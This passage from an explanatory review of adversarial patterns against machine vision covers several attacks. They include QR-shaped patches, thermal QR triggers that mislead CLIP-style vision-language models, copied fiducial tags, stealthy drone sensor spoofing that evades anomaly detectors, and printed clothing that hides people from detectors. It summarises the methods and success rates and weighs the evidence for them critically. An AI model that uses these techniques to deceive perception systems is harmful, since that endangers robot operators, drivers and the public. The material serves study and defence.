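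Brightening also weakened the attack, because it changed colours that the search had chosen. The researchers measured this on 3,492 pictures with patches designed to make the classifier report a "panpipe". The average confidence in that label was higher for the round patch than for the square one over most of the range, but it was almost zero by τ = 80. An attacker therefore has a fairly narrow range of τ to work in, from about 42 for the round patch or 48 for the square one to somewhere below 80, and even the lowest of these values weakens the attack somewhat. The scanning limits come from one phone and one screen, and Chindaudom and colleagues note that the scanning app, reflections, distance and lighting could change them.

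#### Which pictures the patch changed

The best-known figures from the 2022 study come from a different test, with patches that the researchers hadn't brightened. They used InceptionV3 to compute five patches, each meant to produce a different false label, and tried them on 70,000 ImageNet pictures, about 70 per label. The attack's success rate was 95% for pictures of valleys and 94% for forelands, but only 5.25% for monarch butterflies and 4.86% for odometers. If the phone test is a fair guide, these patches wouldn't have scanned, so the study doesn't show a 95% success rate for a working QR code.

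Chindaudom and colleagues conclude that large, repeating scenes are easier to disrupt than objects with distinctive details, such as the numbers on an odometer. Object size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because valleys and monarch butterflies both fill most of the frame. However, the researchers counted any wrong label as a success, even if it wasn't the one the patch was designed to produce. Four of the five most vulnerable labels were valley, foreland, seashore and lakeside, which a classifier could easily confuse with one another. A patch that changed "seashore" to "lakeside" by hiding part of a beach would count as a success, though a blank square might have done the same. The study has no plain-code or blank-square control to separate the effect of the patch's design from the effect of covering part of the image.

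The transfer results have the same problem. The researchers computed the patch for the label "airship" only on InceptionV3, then tried it on two other classifiers. The table gives the share of pictures each classifier labelled wrongly.

| Picture | InceptionV3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 85.94% | 80.00% | 96.30% |
| Dalmatian | 12.31% | 65.31% | 44.44% |
| School bus | 6.90% | 28.30% | 30.77% |
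| Odometer | 2.74% | 38.10% | 29.17% |
| T-shirt | 2.08% | 12.07% | 5.56% |
| Pillow | 3.03% | 4.65% | 0.00% |

Patterns usually become less effective when transferred to other networks, but this patch caused far more errors with odometers and Dalmatians on the other two networks than on the one it was computed for. Transfer alone doesn't readily explain this. The other networks may have been worse at recognising partly covered objects, or at recognising these objects at all. The table shows that the patch can disrupt more than one classifier, but not how much of the disruption the computed colours caused.

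Pictures of T-shirts were among the hardest to disrupt on all three networks. This doesn't show whether a patterned shirt can hide its wearer, because the networks were classifying the garment rather than detecting a person.

The attack was also entirely digital, with no printing or photography. Only the scanning test used a real phone, and it didn't test the attack. All three classifiers date from 2014 or 2015, so the results are mainly of historical interest and are weak evidence about the cameras and robots of 2026.

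#### Later versions

Most of the later work tried to make the codes easier to scan. Chindaudom, Sukasem and colleagues (2020) adjusted the colours for this purpose in *AdversarialQR Revisited*. In *Adversarial Halftone QR Code*, Palakorn, Karin and colleagues (2024) judged that the earlier codes still scanned too poorly for practical use, so they switched to halftone codes, which can carry a picture and remain readable. The new codes scanned better overall on several devices and had about the same attack strength.

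*Sparse adversarial patch attack based on QR code mask* (2024) describes the opposite approach, an attack that alters only the coloured area of the code and leaves the white background alone, because too much noise on the background makes a code unreadable. The attack also alters as few points as it can. On InceptionV3 and ResNet-50, its success rate was between 4.6% and 14.6% higher than those of three standard attacks. Larger codes generally raised the success rate, though not at every step. The rate rose when the code grew from 55 to 60 pixels wide, fell by 1.1% at 65 and rose by 6.4% at 70.

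This method starts from the network's prediction for a particular picture and calculates the noise that will move the output away from that prediction. This is much easier than finding a single sticker that works in many scenes. If someone printed the result, it might stop working after a small change in the view.

Unlike the other tests here, which were digital, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2020) used real traffic signs. In *QR Code Based Patch Attacks in Physical World*, they computed QR-shaped patches and pasted them at a chosen place on the signs. They report that the patches kept a high success rate against a sign classifier. This is some evidence that a computed code can still work after being printed and photographed. But a sign is flat and rigid, and the attacker decides where the patch goes, so it is a far easier target than a person in loose clothing.

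### QR-shaped patterns in heat images

The newest experiments use infrared pictures, in which warm things usually look bright and cold things dark. In *QR-Structured Thermal Triggers for Targeted Semantic Attacks on Infrared Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) aimed to change what a model reports about a scene without hiding the scene. They worked on CLIP-style models, which turn a picture and each candidate phrase into lists of numbers and choose the phrase whose list is most similar to the picture's. Many VLMs process images with this kind of network.

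The pattern starts as a 21-by-21 QR grid. The program leaves the finder patterns and other structural parts unchanged and edits the modules that would normally hold data. A standard code of this size has 208 such modules. The program makes each one cold, neutral or hot, which darkens that part of the picture, leaves it unchanged or brightens it. This allows 3²⁰⁸ patterns, too many for the program to try them all.

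It uses this expression to score how far a pattern is from success:

[ *S*(rival) − *S*(target) + *m*₁ ]₊ + β[ *S*(true) − *S*(target) + *m*₂ ]₊

*S* is the similarity between the picture and a label. The target is the label the attacker wants, and the rival is the best-scoring label other than the target and the true one. The brackets turn any negative result into zero, β sets the weight of the second part, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are safety margins. Suppose the picture shows a person and the attacker wants "dog". The scores are 0.26 for "person", 0.24 for "dog" and 0.22 for "cat", β is 1 and both margins are 0.01. The first part is zero because "dog" already scores higher than "cat" by more than the margin. The second part is 0.03, so the program looks for changes that raise "dog" relative to "person". Further terms penalise patterns that are too dense, too sparse or too fragmented, as well as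 visible damage to the picture.

The attack is black-box, so the program can't calculate gradients. It first looks for a good position and size while treating whole zones of the grid as hot or cold. It then searches over individual modules, adjusts the blur and strength, and finally flips a few modules at a time, keeping each change that lowers the total. With the standard settings, the first three stages try about 2,480 versions, and the program repeats the search for every combination of picture and target. An attacker would need the exact picture and the model's similarity scores, which somebody walking past a camera wouldn't have.

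Chen and colleagues tried to make four models label pictures as "dog", "car" or "bicycle". On average, the attack produced the chosen label in 34.28% of attempts, ranging from 24.79% to 42.95% across models and targets. Three earlier kinds of heat pattern did worse, with averages of 13.87% for grids, 8.58% for hot and cold blocks, and 4.94% for curves. The advantage is large, but researchers had designed those patterns mainly to disrupt detectors, and Chen's group had to adapt them to this task. The test set was also small, with ten pictures for each of 30 labels, and excluded any picture that a model already got wrong.

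They then gave the altered pictures to six VLMs and used GPT-5 to judge whether the captions still matched those of the clean pictures. For LLaVA-1.6, an open VLM, 29.56% of captions kept their original meaning under the QR-shaped attack, compared with 35.78% under the grid attack. For one version of BLIP-2, the figures were 67.00% and 67.89%. The QR-shaped attack's lead over the grid attack was much smaller than in the targeted test, and almost disappeared for BLIP-2. The VLMs also used the same types of image encoder that the researchers had attacked directly, so this is a weaker test of transfer than one on unrelated models.

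The altered codes keep the layout of a QR code but probably don't scan. Chen and colleagues report no scanning test, and nothing in the objective preserves a message. The 208 editable modules hold all 26 bytes of a standard code this small, including the spare bytes for repairs. Even the highest protection level can restore only about 30% of the bytes, so an unrestricted search over the modules would almost certainly destroy the data. The low contrast and blur would make the codes even harder to read.

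This attack, too, exists only in digital images. Reproducing it on a real object would require a grid of warm and cold patches whose temperatures stayed different as the surroundings changed. Several of the same researchers describe another QR-inspired attack on infrared VLMs (*InfraQR*, Li, Han and colleagues, 2026).

### Patterns that make objects easier to recognise

The search method used to find misleading patterns can also find helpful ones. Salman and colleagues used a program to adjust patches to reduce a classifier's error instead of increasing it. They computed a separate patch for each label and placed it only on pictures with that label. A patch covering 5% of the image raised ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures by 26.3%. On pictures with 15 types of simulated damage, a patch of the same size raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points, although the search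 had used no damaged pictures.

The team also printed some of these patches on an ordinary inkjet printer and taped them to four household objects. They photographed each object in 18 positions, with and without its patch, and ran the pictures through ResNet-18, a smaller classifier.

| Object | Correct without the patch | Correct with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 22% | 83% |
| Eggnog container | 22% | 44% |
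| Coffee pot | 39% | 56% |
| Toy warplane | 67% | 83% |

With only 18 positions, the gains for the coffee pot and the warplane were three photographs each. The racing car's gain of 11 is harder to attribute to chance. In a flight simulator, the researchers computed a surface for a landing pad and tested it with a drone that estimated its position from camera images. The drone landed faster and more reliably on this pad than on a standard one, including in simulated fog.

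A system that relies entirely on a QR code to name an object fails when something covers the code, but a classifier can still recognise an object that has lost one of these helpful patches. The patch also doesn't always determine the label the classifier gives. Salman and colleagues put patches for the wrong label on small pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten labels. The classifier gave the picture's true label 60.3% of the time and the patch's label 31.2% of the time. When the patch matched the picture's true label, the classifier was right 98.93% of the time.

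An attacker's patch is usually much more dominant, which the researchers attribute to how it is computed. They optimised their helpful patches only on pictures of the right object, so the process did not select for patches that could override a different one. An attacker's program uses many unrelated scenes and selects for patterns that override the contents of all of them. The size and direction of a printed pattern's effect on a network therefore depend heavily on what somebody optimised it to do.

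### What the QR form contributes

The strength of these attacks comes mainly from the search over individual modules. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, success fell most without this search and less without the fixed QR structure. In the earlier classifier tests, the square patch with a code was trained about as quickly as the one without, so the code didn't noticeably help there.

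The QR format also restricts the attacker, because a code that has to scan needs its dark modules, or at least its clean background, and may need colours that weaken the attack. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) argues more generally that stronger attacks need large changes with few such structural constraints.

The main benefit to the attacker is that a QR code looks innocent. People are used to seeing QR codes on posters and parcels and may not wonder why one is there, especially if it opens a real web page. Chindaudom and colleagues suggest a second benefit. A system that cuts suspicious patches out of its images would also lose the code's message, though this would matter only if the system needed the message.

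QR codes like these could plausibly look innocent to people, but the experiments barely tested this. The 2022 study didn't test whether people noticed anything odd about a code with coloured noise between its modules. The infrared study used a formula, not human observers, to measure how similar the altered picture was to the original. A code may also look less ordinary on a person than on a parcel, and a large one across somebody's chest could attract attention.

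## Demonstrations with fake tags, swapped codes and false number plates

A spoofed marker works even when a program decodes it correctly, because the program wrongly treats the result as proof of where a robot is, what a product costs or which car has driven past.

A fiducial marker such as an AprilTag carries only an identity number, so it gives no grounds for that trust. Li (2025) notes in *Adjustable AprilTags For Identity Secured Tasks* that designers use a small selection of the possible patterns, chosen to differ in many cells so that software rarely confuses two tags. This protects against misreading but not copying, because two prints of the same tag produce the same bits and the software can't tell who printed or placed either one.

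### A copied tag in a warehouse

Few published trials have tested a copied tag on a working robot, but the result would depend largely on the robot's rules. Suppose the robot in the earlier loading-bay example is driving along the corridor. It estimates from the last tag it passed and the turning of its wheels that it is 12 metres from the start, with a typical error of 10 centimetres. Somebody has taped up a copy of tag 17, whose original hangs in a loading bay 50 metres from the start. The robot measures the copy as 2 metres ahead, looks up tag 17 in its map and calculates that it is at 48 metres. If the program accepts this position, the robot may turn into a wall where the map shows a doorway.

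A simple check would catch the mistake. The program divides the difference between the expected and measured positions by the typical error, then squares the result. If errors follow a bell curve, the answer exceeds 9 only about three times in a thousand. Here the difference is 36 metres and the typical error is 0.1 metres, which gives 129,600, so the program should ignore the tag. A laser scanner could also show that the surroundings look like a corridor, not a loading bay.

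The same check is much weaker against small changes. If somebody peels off a genuine tag and sticks it back 20 centimetres to the side, the answer is only 4, and the robot accepts the false position. That could be enough to make it miss a shelf. The check doesn't work at all just after a restart, when the robot has no expected position and may rely on the first tag it detects. A robot that stops whenever its sensors disagree is safer, but it also lets somebody stop it with a piece of paper.

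Li considers such attacks unlikely in a warehouse because the operator controls every tag. That is reasonable for attacks by outsiders, but a worker who moves a tagged shelf without updating the map causes the same error by accident.

### Landing drones and altered video

A drone that lands on a marker has a harder task, because the marker may be on something that moves. In *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023) simulated a drone that lands on a vehicle carrying an ArUco marker. The drone climbs until its camera can detect the marker, moves closer, and starts landing once it is within a set distance.

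If somebody covered the real marker and laid a copy of the same size on a nearby roof, the drone would probably fly to the copy. Its motion sensors would not reveal the swap, because the copy shifts in the picture exactly as a genuine landing pad in that spot would. To detect the fraud, the drone needs separate information about where the pad should be, such as coordinates that the vehicle sends by radio.

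A copy of the wrong size is easier to detect. If the copy is twice the proper size, the drone calculates its height as half the real value. When it descends by 1 metre, the calculated height falls by only half a metre, which conflicts with readings from its other sensors. A drone that doesn't check for this might cut its motors at twice the intended height.

Khazraei and colleagues studied a different attack, which leaves the scene alone. Their attacker has broken into the drone's communications and replaces the camera images and sensor readings on their way to the controller. False images alone would probably give the attack away, because the drone would respond to them and its GPS and motion sensors would record the response. The attacker therefore falsifies everything together, and makes the false deviation grow as a real one would:

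*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x̂*ₜ, *u*ₜ) − *f*(*x̂*ₜ − *s*ₜ, *u*ₜ)

Here *f* predicts the drone's next state (its position, speed and tilt) from its current state and motor commands *u*ₜ. The drone's software estimates the state *x̂*ₜ during the attack, and *s*ₜ is the deviation the attack has caused so far. The formula compares two imaginary drones that start *s*ₜ apart and receive the same commands. If they differ in speed by 0.1 metres per second, their positions move apart by about 10 centimetres each second. A sudden jump of 5 metres would break the rule. In the simulator, the method made the drone land in the wrong place without triggering either of two types of anomaly detector.

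This attacker needs live access to the drone's data, which somebody with a printed tag doesn't have, so the study is evidence about hacked drones. It matters for printed tags too, because comparing the camera with other sensors works only while those sensors give accurate readings, and only against changes too abrupt for the drone's own motion to explain.

### Tags in public places

Li is more worried about public roads, where nobody controls every printed surface. The example is a driverless bus with an AprilTag on its roof. At a busy junction, larger vehicles may hide most of the bus, but roadside cameras above the traffic can still detect the tag. They calculate the bus's position and send it to the bus by radio. If another vehicle carries a copy of the tag, the cameras may send the bus that vehicle's position instead.

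Li proposes replacing the printed tag with an electronic screen. When the cameras detect two identical tags, they alert the bus. The bus then displays a new pattern and sends its number to the cameras, so they can ignore the vehicle that still shows the old one. An attacker might follow the bus and copy each new pattern, so the bus changes its tag and the cameras take their picture at a prearranged moment.

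Li reports no experiments, and the timing most needs testing. If the attacker's equipment can copy a pattern in 50 milliseconds, the roadside camera has to take its picture within 50 milliseconds of the change. The clocks have to agree more closely than that, and the screen has to finish changing before the camera's exposure begins. Guessing is less of a threat, because an attacker choosing at random from 250 patterns has a 1 in 250 chance of matching one change and about a 1 in 16 million chance of matching three in a row.

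The procedure also has a gap, because it starts only when the cameras detect two copies of the same tag. If a bridge or a lorry hides the real bus, the cameras detect only the fake tag, and the system doesn't request a change. Changing the tag regularly would help. The scheme also depends on the radio link, since an attacker who can send false messages to the cameras could announce a new tag number for the bus. Established methods can secure that link, but then the radio messages identify the bus, and the tag only helps the cameras find it.

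### QR codes that change with distance

At the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Pulkit Garg, Robin Verma, Somitra Sanadhya and Gaurav Gupta presented QR codes that decode differently depending on the camera's distance. A person who checks such a code with a phone may therefore get a different message from a machine that scans it from farther away. Laskov (2026) explains in *Hacking everything with tricky QR codes* that a camera loses fine detail as it moves away, and that the code is designed so that this loss changes the message. Laskov expects the technique to be useful for phishing and singles out industrial sites as a concern.

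Barcodes that give different data at different distances began as a convenience. Palomäki, Montoya Freire and Di Francesco blended colours in barcodes so that near and far users of a public display got different data on ordinary phones. *Dual-Message QR Codes* (2024) achieves a similar effect in black and white and reports the distances at which it works. One suggested use is a wedding card that opens a film about the bride at one distance and a film about the groom at another.

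The method relies on a shortcut in common QR software. The free library ZXing decides whether a module is dark or light from the single pixel at its centre in the camera image. Up close, that pixel covers a tiny spot on the paper, but from farther away it averages the brightness of a larger area. The designers therefore give the centre of each module the colour needed for the near message and the rest of it the colour needed for the far one. In one code, each module was 29 pixels wide and its centre 7 pixels wide, or about 6% of the area. A white centre in a black module reads as white from nearby but averages to almost black from a distance, where the camera pixel covers most of the module.

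An iPhone X read the two messages at these distances:

| Code | Near message | Far message |
|---|---|---|
| On a computer screen | about 30 cm | about 50 cm |
| On paper, 4 cm wide | about 20 cm | about 40 cm |

In another test, six people scanned 6-centimetre printed codes with four combinations of phone and app. A message counted as readable only if all six people could read it within eight seconds. Both messages were readable when the centres were 5, 7 or 9 pixels wide. Larger centres favoured the near message and smaller ones the far message. The exception was the built-in camera of a Samsung A53, which consistently returned the far message, so the same code can give different results on two phones held at the same distance.

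These tests used cooperative people and small codes, and nobody tried to deceive a machine. By simple geometry, a code ten times as wide should switch messages at about ten times the distance, so a 40-centimetre poster might give one message at 2 metres and another at 4. A technician who checked it at arm's length would find nothing wrong, while a robot across the room would decode the other message. Software could guard against this by sampling several points in each module and rejecting codes in which many modules have centres that don't match their edges, although that might also reject some decorative codes.

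### Swapped barcodes and false plates

Shops have dealt with swapped codes for decades. A till uses the identity number in a product's barcode to look up the price, so a swapped label can change the price even when the scanner reads it correctly. In 2012, police in California arrested a software executive on suspicion of sticking home-made barcodes on Lego sets to buy them cheaply. In a French case from 2018, according to press reports, a teenager weighed a games console worth about €340 on a supermarket's fruit scale, stuck the resulting label on the box and paid about €9 at a self-checkout.

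Many self-checkouts weigh each item after it is scanned and compare the result with the product's stored weight. This catches a coffee machine with the barcode of a packet of noodles, but not an expensive bottle of wine with the barcode of a cheap one. It might not have caught the console either, because the label was based on the console's own weight. Some shops therefore also use cameras and a neural network to check whether the item looks like the product its barcode names, and staff make spot checks.

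In 2019 the designer Kate Rose launched a range of clothes printed with imitation number plates. Rose wanted automatic plate readers to record the printed plates as passing cars and so fill surveillance databases with useless entries, not to hide the wearer. The idea is plausible, because a basic reader looks for a plate-shaped area of characters and doesn't need to detect a car around it. But neither the launch nor later coverage seems to have included a count of how often a working roadside reader recorded the clothes, so the success rate is unknown.

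An operator could filter out most such readings by requiring the image to show a vehicle around the plate, or by checking the number against the vehicle register. A copied plate on a real car is harder to detect. If the thief copies the number from a car of the same model and colour, the reading will match the register. A second sighting may expose the copy, for example if cameras in London and Edinburgh record the same number an hour apart.

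### Codes that deceive people

Most reported fraud with QR codes targets people. New York City's transport department warned drivers after finding fraudulent codes on parking meters, according to Help Net Security's *QR codes are getting colorful, fancy, and dangerous* (2026). In QR phishing, or "quishing", the phone decodes the address correctly and the driver decides whether to trust it. The driver usually has little basis for that decision, because people can't read the address until the phone has scanned the code.

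*Scanned and Scammed* describes three experiments with 1,876 participants who carried out everyday tasks such as paying online. Only 13% recognised a fraudulent payment request when it came as a QR code, compared with 46% when they entered the payment details by hand. This is good evidence that swapped codes fool people, but the experiments didn't test machine vision.

The two problems occur together when software acts on a code before anyone has looked at its contents. *Medusa Attack* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined the security hazards of QR scanners built into other apps. Such a scanner can pass the decoded text straight to the app's functions, much as a robot's reader passes a tag number to its navigation program. In both cases, the program has to make the checks a cautious person would make.

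Help Net Security also describes ALFA, a tool from researchers at Deakin University that assesses a QR code by its visual structure before the phone opens the link. It focuses on codes with colours, logos and unusual shapes, because existing security filters handle them poorly. A plain black-and-white sticker on a parking meter would probably have fewer visual features for it to analyse.

### What a signature can and can't prove

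A digital signature lets a reader check that a code came from its supposed issuer. The issuer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. In a toy version of the RSA method, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the issuer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. The code then contains both 4 and 16. The reader calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the message. A forger who wants to sign the message 5 has to find a number that passes the same test. With numbers this small, trial and error soon gives 14. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so trial and error is hopeless.

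The signature doesn't prevent copying. Anyone can photograph the code containing 4 and 16 and print it somewhere else, and the copy will pass the signature check. An attacker could also combine two genuine signed codes into one that scans differently depending on distance, if both have the same size and protection level.

Digital signatures are also too large for some of the tags that robots use. A common type of modern signature takes 512 bits, while a 6-by-6 tag holds 36. A QR code has room for a signature, but its smaller modules are harder to read from a distance.

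To detect a copied or moved code, the reader has to check something besides the message:

| What the reader checks | Forged code | Copy put up elsewhere | Genuine tag moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature only | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Signed position, against the robot's own estimate | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected unless the move is small |
| A secret pattern that keeps changing | Rejected unless guessed | Rejected after the next change | Accepted |
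| A material that nobody can reproduce | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

Identity cards use the holder's face to detect copied codes. *QR code for offline ID*, guidance from the Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure, covers codes that contain a signed photograph. If a thief presents a copy of someone else's code, the signature is valid but the face doesn't match. The guidance also tells issuers to allow for key changes and to keep their public keys in a registry, so that each code needs only a short reference to the right key.

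For payments, Wu and Zeng's *Do You See How I Pose?* describes a shop scanner that records how the customer is holding the phone while it reads the code, and uses that pose as a second check that the right phone is presenting it. A robot could similarly use a tag's surroundings as a check. *QfaR* describes a reader that uses a database of code locations to narrow down which code it is scanning. Its designers wanted longer range, not security, and ordinary phones could scan a 3.6-centimetre code from 7.5 metres. But the same kind of database could also flag a code that appears where none should be.

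In *Linking Physical Objects to Their Digital Twins via Fiducial Markers* (2021), Schwartz, Geng and colleagues propose markers made from tiny spheres of liquid crystal. The spheres settle at random during manufacture, so each marker reflects light in a unique pattern that nobody can copy, even with the same materials. But the pattern is visible only close up, so two markers with the same number look alike from across a room.

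A robot may still be able to tell the spheres from a paper copy at a distance. The spheres reflect circularly polarised light, in which the direction of vibration rotates either clockwise or anticlockwise. A robot with two cameras, one filtered for each direction, could subtract one picture from the other. Ordinary surfaces look nearly the same in both pictures and mostly cancel out, and so should a printed copy. Schwartz and colleagues used this subtraction to pick out letters on a coating several metres away outdoors, although a thin branch that moved between the two photographs remained visible. They didn't test the method against forgeries, and an attacker who obtained similar spheres could make a marker that passed this check at that range.

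## Physical trials of patches and clothing that hide people

A pattern that hides a person is easier to disrupt than a copied tag, which works whenever a camera can read it. The pattern's particular colours and shapes have to reach the neural network, and printers, cloth and cameras all alter them. Researchers have therefore tested printed patterns by filming people wearing them. In the strongest recent trials, patterned shirts and trousers, sometimes with a hat, hid the wearer in roughly 80% to 96% of video frames, though hiding someone for a whole video is much harder. Those figures apply mainly to detectors that the researchers had used to compute the pattern, usually with the wearer a few metres from the camera.

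### From a held board to a T-shirt

The first trials used a board about 40 centimetres square, which a person held in front of their body. Thys and colleagues computed its pattern using full access to the detection model YOLOv2. Their best result, a detection rate of 26%, comes from edited photographs. They also filmed people holding a printed board and judged that it seemed to work quite well, but they did not report how many people or frames they tested. The board had to be in the right place, presumably because they had always put the patch at the centre of the body when computing the pattern.

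A pattern for a T-shirt is harder to design because the cloth folds as the wearer moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, filmed people walking in a shirt printed with a checkerboard and tracked how the corners of the squares shifted from frame to frame. Their program could then bend each candidate pattern as the real cloth had bent. They computed patterns for two detectors they had full access to, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, and printed the patterns on white T-shirts.

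The main test consisted of 24 videos with 928 frames, according to the appendix to Xu's *Adversarial T-shirt*. Two or three people walked side by side or at different distances from the camera, and one of them wore the patterned shirt. Under the rule that the group set out for its digital tests, an attack succeeded if the detector missed that person and still found the companion in ordinary clothes. The printed shirts had these success rates:

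| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch from Thys and colleagues | 18% | 14% |
| New pattern, computed without cloth folds | 37% | 26% |
| New pattern, computed with cloth folds | 57% | 47% |

At the same confidence threshold of 0.7, both detectors found more than 97% of people in normal clothing, so chance misses explain very little of this.

The new patterns had done better on screen, at 74% for YOLOv2 and 61% for Faster R-CNN. Smoothing the YOLOv2 pattern made it less effective on screen but, up to a point, more effective in print. With a weak penalty for roughness, it succeeded in 82% of frames on screen and 51% in print. A stronger penalty gave a smoother pattern that succeeded in 74% on screen and 57% in print. Xu's group suggests that a real camera may not capture sharp patterns well. Further smoothing lowered the rates to 69% on screen and 55% in print.

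### Other detectors and other angles

Someone who wears such a shirt in public usually doesn't know which detector is running. On screen, the patterns that Xu and colleagues computed for one of their two detectors fooled the other only 10% to 13% of the time. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* tested whether patterns on printed posters and clothes could fool detectors they weren't computed for. For the posters, the researchers took 630 photographs at 15 places, from two distances and with the poster at two heights. Their best patch performed poorly when held upside down, so its effect didn't come simply from having busy colours and shapes of that size.

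In the clothing test, one person wore eight different patterned shirts at ten places. The researchers photographed each shirt four times per place, from the front and back and at two distances. When the shirt's pattern had been computed on YOLOv2, that detector drew no box on the wearer in about half the photographs. These shirts didn't work well on other detectors. With only 40 photographs per shirt, a 50% result has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

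Results with posters were also a poor guide to results with shirts. The detector FCOS was the easiest to fool with a poster, even though the researchers hadn't used it to compute any of the patterns, but it was quite robust against the shirts. They suggest this is because a shirt looks more like the clothing in the detector's training pictures than a poster does.

An old pattern can also fail against a new version of the same detector. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) reports that patches made for YOLOv2 transfer poorly to YOLOv3, which is better at detecting small objects and can give one object several labels. In *VFACamou* (2026), an older patch called AdvYolo scored 47.78% against YOLOv8 but 0.12% against YOLOv9.

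The early shirts also required the wearer to face the camera. Xu's shirt worked well up to about 20 degrees from straight on, but its success rate dropped sharply at 30 degrees, when part of the pattern was out of view. Covering the whole garment with copies of a patch only partly helps, because the camera then records fragments of several copies and the fragments may not work.

In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) therefore computed a texture in which every piece affects the detector. Their program treats the pattern as a tile that wraps around from left to right and from top to bottom. At each step it cuts a piece from a random position, even across a join, and adjusts the tile so that the piece lowers the detector's scores. A tailor then made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from polyester printed with the repeating tile.

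Hu and colleagues filmed three people turning slowly 2 metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors, and collected 192 frames for each garment. They counted an attack as successful if none of the detector's boxes overlapped the wearer's true outline box by more than 0.5, where overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They averaged the success rate over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Against YOLOv2, the average was 89.3% for the dress, 77.1% for the T-shirt and 28.7% for the skirt, compared with 9.2% for clothing in random colours. The detector almost always missed wearers seen from the front or back, and less often those seen from the side, where the camera recorded less of the cloth.

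The textures also scored 93.0% against Faster R-CNN and 70.1% against YOLOv3. The researchers halved the size of the pictures before running YOLOv3, so the second score wasn't measured under that detector's usual conditions.

They also put the patch from Thys and colleagues on a garment. The patch had cut YOLOv2's average precision from 100% to 35.2% when pasted onto photographs, but the printed version cut precision only to 99.5% on people who were turning round. It had some effect when the wearer faced the camera, but almost none on average.

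### How printers, cloth and cameras weaken a pattern

A printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen. *DOEPatch* (2023) reports that the range of hues had visibly shifted in a phone photograph of a 30-centimetre-wide patch on a white cotton T-shirt. Attackers can allow for this in advance. Xu's group printed 960 coloured cells on a shirt, photographed them, and fitted a formula that predicts how each screen colour will look in print. They then used the predicted colours when searching for a pattern.

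Patches seem to lose more of their effect to the camera than to the printer. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, the researchers made "paper dolls" by laying small printed patches on printed photographs of people. The dolls had no cloth and the printouts were accurate, yet the patches worked only slightly better than on the posters. They concluded that most of the loss comes from the imaging process, which includes the camera's own corrections, the division of the scene into pixels, and compression.

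*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that two older kinds of patch lost much of their effect when printed. They lowered YOLOv3's average confidence in the objects it detected from 0.96 to 0.55 when inserted digitally, but only to 0.88 when printed and placed in the scene. Faster R-CNN's confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.77 with the digital patches and to 0.93 with the printed ones.

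Printing doesn't always weaken a patch. In *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022), researchers taped a printed patch to the bonnets of two toy cars and drove them towards a camera, recording about 80 frames per video. The printed patch did slightly better than the digital one. The researchers attribute this to the printed patch staying exactly in place on the car, whereas the program that pastes the digital patch into pictures makes small placement errors. A toy car is rigid and its bonnet is flat, so the camera's view of the patch stays close to the views used to design it.

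A pattern covers fewer pixels when it is farther from the camera. Suppose a camera's view is 4 metres wide at a distance of 2 metres, and the software shrinks each picture to 416 pixels across, as Xu's group did. A pattern 40 centimetres wide then covers about 42 pixels at 2 metres and 10 pixels at 8 metres. Ten pixels can't hold much detail, though they may be enough to show that something is there, and the rest of the body is still visible. Xu's shirt worked well up to about 4 metres, and beyond 7 metres the camera couldn't record its pattern clearly. Printed patches 24 centimetres wide in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. A larger print helps. Lee and Kolter had to enlarge their patch to suppress detections of distant objects, and even then it failed on objects the detector was sufficiently sure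 of.

Designing patterns to allow for folds in the fabric has had mixed results. It raised the success rate of Xu's printed shirt against YOLOv2 from 37% to 57%. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, a similar method made the shirts less effective, apparently because the extra distortion made it harder to find a good pattern. The results may differ because Xu's group copied the way real shirts bend, while the other group's program crumpled the pattern at random.

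Posture and light also matter. With the camera 1 to 2 metres away, Xu's shirt hid a person running on the spot in 63% of frames, a crouching person in 53% and a sitting person in 32%. Covering part of the pattern with a hand could also make it fail. Against YOLOv2, the shirt succeeded in 64% of frames indoors and 47% outdoors, which the researchers attributed to more variable conditions such as lighting. Busy backgrounds mattered less, and the shirt still worked in 73% of frames in an office full of objects and people.

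### Clothing from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods simulate more of these changes during the search. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, simulated a person walking in a shirt, trousers and hat, with cloth that ranged from light and soft to heavy and stiff. Their program scored whole walking sequences, whereas earlier programs treated each frame separately. It gave the most weight to the frames in which the detector was most confident, because a single clear detection can reveal the wearer. It could use only six colours per garment, all of which the printer could reproduce.

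The researchers used YOLOv3 to compute the patterns, then printed the clothes and filmed people wearing them from a height of 2.5 to 3 metres, similar to a security camera's. They recorded 48 videos, half of them indoors, from 12 directions, starting 3 metres from the wearer. Each video had about 180 frames. A frame counted as a success if the detector's confidence was below 0.3 or its box overlapped the person by less than 0.1. The table gives the average share of successful frames per video.

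| Detector | Rendered clothes | Worn clothes |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, used to compute the pattern | 94.7% | 86.2% |
| YOLOv8 | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| YOLOX | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| SSD | 87.7% | 69.6% |
| Deformable DETR | 91.1% | 62.8% |

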